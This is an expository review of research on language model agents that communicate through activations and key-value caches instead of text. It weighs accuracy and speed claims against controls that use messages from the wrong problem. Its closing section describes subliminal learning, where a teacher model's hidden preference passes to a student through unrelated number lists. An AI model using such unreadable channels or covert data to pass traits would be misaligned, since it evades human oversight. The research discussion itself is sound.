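Language models usually exchange text, which one model writes token by token and another reads. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) instead pauses one model at a middle layer, combines its activation with one from another model, and lets the computation continue. The paper reports improvements of up to 27% over text with less than a quarter of the computation.

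Most later systems send the key–value cache. For every token a model processes, each layer computes two vectors from the activation, a key and a value, and stores them in this cache. The keys determine how much each earlier token influences a later one, and the values determine what the earlier token contributes. A model that receives a suitable cache can use information from a text without processing the text itself.

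Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models that read the same question. They match each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token that covers most of the same characters, and pair up the layers starting from the last. At each paired layer, a trained network F, the fuser, computes a correction from both caches:

new cache = C_receiver + F(C_receiver, C_sender)

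Training changes only the fuser, and the two language models stay frozen. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 35.5% for the receiver alone, 41.0% with a text message and 42.9% with the cache. The text version took 1.52 seconds per question and the cache version 0.40, mainly because the sender in the text version had to generate about 80 tokens. With a sender from another family, Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was 45.9% with the cache and 41.4% with text. In that comparison, the fuser appears to have been trained on similar questions, but the models in the text version were not.

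Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the problem of matching spaces by using copies of one model. Their system, LatentMAS, uses the copies as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Instead of writing text, each of the first three feeds its final activation back in as its next input, up to 80 times. Before each activation is fed back, a linear map moves it closer to the region where token embeddings lie. The resulting inputs are nokens in Watkins's sense, since they are not the embedding of any token. Each of the three passes its whole cache to the next copy, and only the solver writes text.

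Over nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same team communicating in text. It was also about four times as fast and produced 70.8% fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy varied by benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS scored 1.5 points higher than the text version on school mathematics problems but 0.2 points lower on a set of science questions.

Several systems link different model families. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) transfers caches from Mistral to Qwen, and *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) translates caches across families so that the receiver reads no text. *J-Comm* (2026) sends messages from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, using 109,566 pairs of matching tokens as shared landmarks. Part of each message is a set of weights on 32 of these tokens. Llama correctly answered 40 of 198 difficult science questions on its own, 73 with a text message and 75 with vectors.

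It is easier to show that sending vectors saves time than that it improves accuracy. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), communicating in text was 5.1 to 8.8 times slower than the fastest cache method, because writing the message took most of the time.

### Capacity and content

Researchers often say vectors are appealing because they can carry more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, as much as about 4,200 tokens. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that 64 tokens from a larger vocabulary carry at most about 1,101 bits, however much the sender's activations contain. If two different internal states lead to the same tokens, the receiver can't tell the states apart.

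But capacity is only an upper limit. Specifying a random vector exactly can take all 65,536 bits, and the vector still tells the receiver nothing. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula:

capacity = m × d_eff × log₂ B

Here m is the number of vectors, d_eff is the number of coordinates effectively available, and B is the number of distinguishable values for each coordinate. The formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur. If activations vary in 1–3% of their dimensions, as Mabrok estimates, 41 to 123 of the 4,096 coordinates would be effectively available. With 50 effective coordinates and 16 distinguishable values (4 bits) for each, one vector could carry 50 × 4 = 200 bits, about as much as 13 tokens.

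A model computes its cache from the text it has read, so the cache also can't contain more information about a problem than that text and the model's weights do. A question of 100 tokens contains at most 1,560 bits, however many numbers the cache takes up. In LatentMAS, the next copy has the same weights and receives the same question, so in principle it could compute everything the earlier copies send, and the cache only saves it that work.

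Zou and colleagues prove that expressing a model's latent steps losslessly in text can require hundreds of times as many tokens as there are steps (377 times for Qwen3-8B). The proof assumes that the vectors use the available space in a particular way. It concerns what the vectors could express and doesn't show that the next model uses any of that information.

### Sending a message from the wrong problem

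A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used the message's content. The extra network may have improved its answers regardless of the message, or the extra input may have changed how it works through a problem. To find out, researchers can give the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different problem, so that the form is normal but the content is wrong.

In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried this with the published version of Cache-to-Cache. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.4 points. When every message came from a different question than the one the receiver was answering, the gain was still 15.0 points.

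One of Fu and colleagues' own experiments suggests the same thing. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 points across four benchmarks when the receiver was paired with a copy of itself, and by 11.0 points when it was paired with a different model. They interpret the 1.5-point difference as evidence that the other model contributes something of its own, though this would be a small part of the total gain.

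*LatComm* (2026) includes an even simpler control, which replaces the encoded context with a "constant packet". A small Gemma model scored 27.7% without training, 54.0% with the constant packet and 59.0% with real messages. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore required no information about the particular problem.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) split the effect of LatentMAS messages in the same way. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points. Messages from other problems produced 8.3 points of that gain, and having the right content added the other 6.7 (95% interval 0.4 to 12.5).

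They also had the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics, the receiver scored 5.2 points higher with the sender's message than with one from another problem, but 2.0 points lower than with its own, though the 2.0-point difference could be chance. The content of the sender's message helped on these problems, but the receiver may not have needed another model to supply it.

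The clearest evidence that a cache can carry content comes from *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026). The sender saw a list that matched four made-up names with four made-up words, all random seven-letter strings. The receiver saw only one of the words and had to choose the matching name. With LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B got all 1,500 answers right. When the cache came from a different list, accuracy fell to 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the receiver often gave the answer that fitted that list.

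On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, the same swap made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7% of the school mathematics problems with either cache. Filling the cache with random numbers reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, so it was not ignoring the cache.

Wu and colleagues designed their own system, Draft-KV, to depend on the content of its messages. The sender drafts an answer in words, and the system sends the draft's keys and values through a trained linear map. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Draft-KV and the other systems. For the made-up names, "no message" means a cache filled with zeros.

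| System | Test | No message | Message from another problem | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | Science questions | 39.1 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| Cache-to-Cache | Made-up names | 6.0 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| LatentMAS | Made-up names | 1.8 | 11.1 | 100 |
| Draft-KV | General knowledge | 37.5 | 36.4 | 78.0 |

Cache-to-Cache failed to convey the names, but the receiver found nearly all of them when Cheng and colleagues put the list in its prompt as text. The system is normally trained with both models reading the same question, which does little to teach it to send information that only one model has.

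Even a message with real content may use a code that works for only one task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports no detectable benefit from reusing the agents' learned channel on different tasks without more training, and concludes that they had not developed a general language.

### Could text have carried the same thing?

If a model gives "dog" a slightly higher probability than "cat" and sends only the word "dog", the message doesn't show that "cat" was almost as likely. A vector can preserve both possibilities, but so can the phrase "dog or cat". Showing that a vector conveys more than a single word therefore doesn't show that it conveys more than language can.

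Draft-KV provides the best comparison, because Wu and colleagues also sent the same drafts as text. Across 35 combinations of models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 5.9 points higher with vectors than with text. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, the general-knowledge score was 78.0% with vectors and 72.1% with text. Wu and colleagues conclude that the vectors preserve information that the text loses.

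Something is probably lost when the sender uses text instead of vectors, but it may be quite ordinary. The sender alone scored 75.0%, so the small receiver did worse with the text than if it had copied the sender's answers. Part of the gap may come from the receiver reading the text poorly, since the vector connection was trained in how to answer such questions and the receiver of the text was not. The vectors may also reveal which option the sender ranked second. On the ARC-Challenge questions, the receiver corrected 24.1% of the sender's wrong answers, which would make sense if the right answer was often a close second. A test of both explanations could add the sender's probability for each option to the text and give the receiver equal training in reading such messages.

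When Wu and colleagues sent the keys and values from the question but not from the draft, it made almost no difference which question they came from. The useful content appeared once the sender had begun to put an answer into words.

An example from *Latent-Lens* (2026) shows why training matters in these comparisons. A vision model sends information about a picture to a small text model, and the paper describes the vectors as preserving what the vision model "cannot express faithfully in tokens". In one case, the system with vectors correctly answered 8, while the ordinary text version got it wrong. But a text version with additional training also answered 8. The answer could be put into words, so the error came from the first text message or the model reading it.

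Most of these benchmarks could not reveal an inexpressible concept. The answer to a question with four options carries 2 bits, which a single letter can convey. The vectors may contain much more, but the score doesn't depend on it. A better task would resemble the colour game, with targets that people can tell apart but struggle to describe. The sender might have to pick out one texture among a hundred similar ones. Researchers could then compare its vectors with the best text of equal capacity, written by a model trained just as long for the task. If the vectors still led to better scores, and longer texts didn't close the gap, the loss of a few alternatives would not easily explain the result.

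### Numbers that transmit a love of cats

Ordinary text can also carry something that its words don't express. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They trained a student model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the preference and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

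The effect depends on the two models having the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues found that it generally disappeared when the teacher and student were built on different base models. The likely reason is that a strong preference for cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student that starts with the same weights can learn to imitate those changes through weight shifts that also make it favour cats. A model with different weights needs different shifts to imitate the same numbers, and those shifts have no particular connection to cats.

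The numbers therefore work more like an adjustment to one particular network than like a word for cats. The student doesn't have to interpret them, and the preference they transmit is easy to name. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. It studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its training service. The explanation may therefore not extend to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably.
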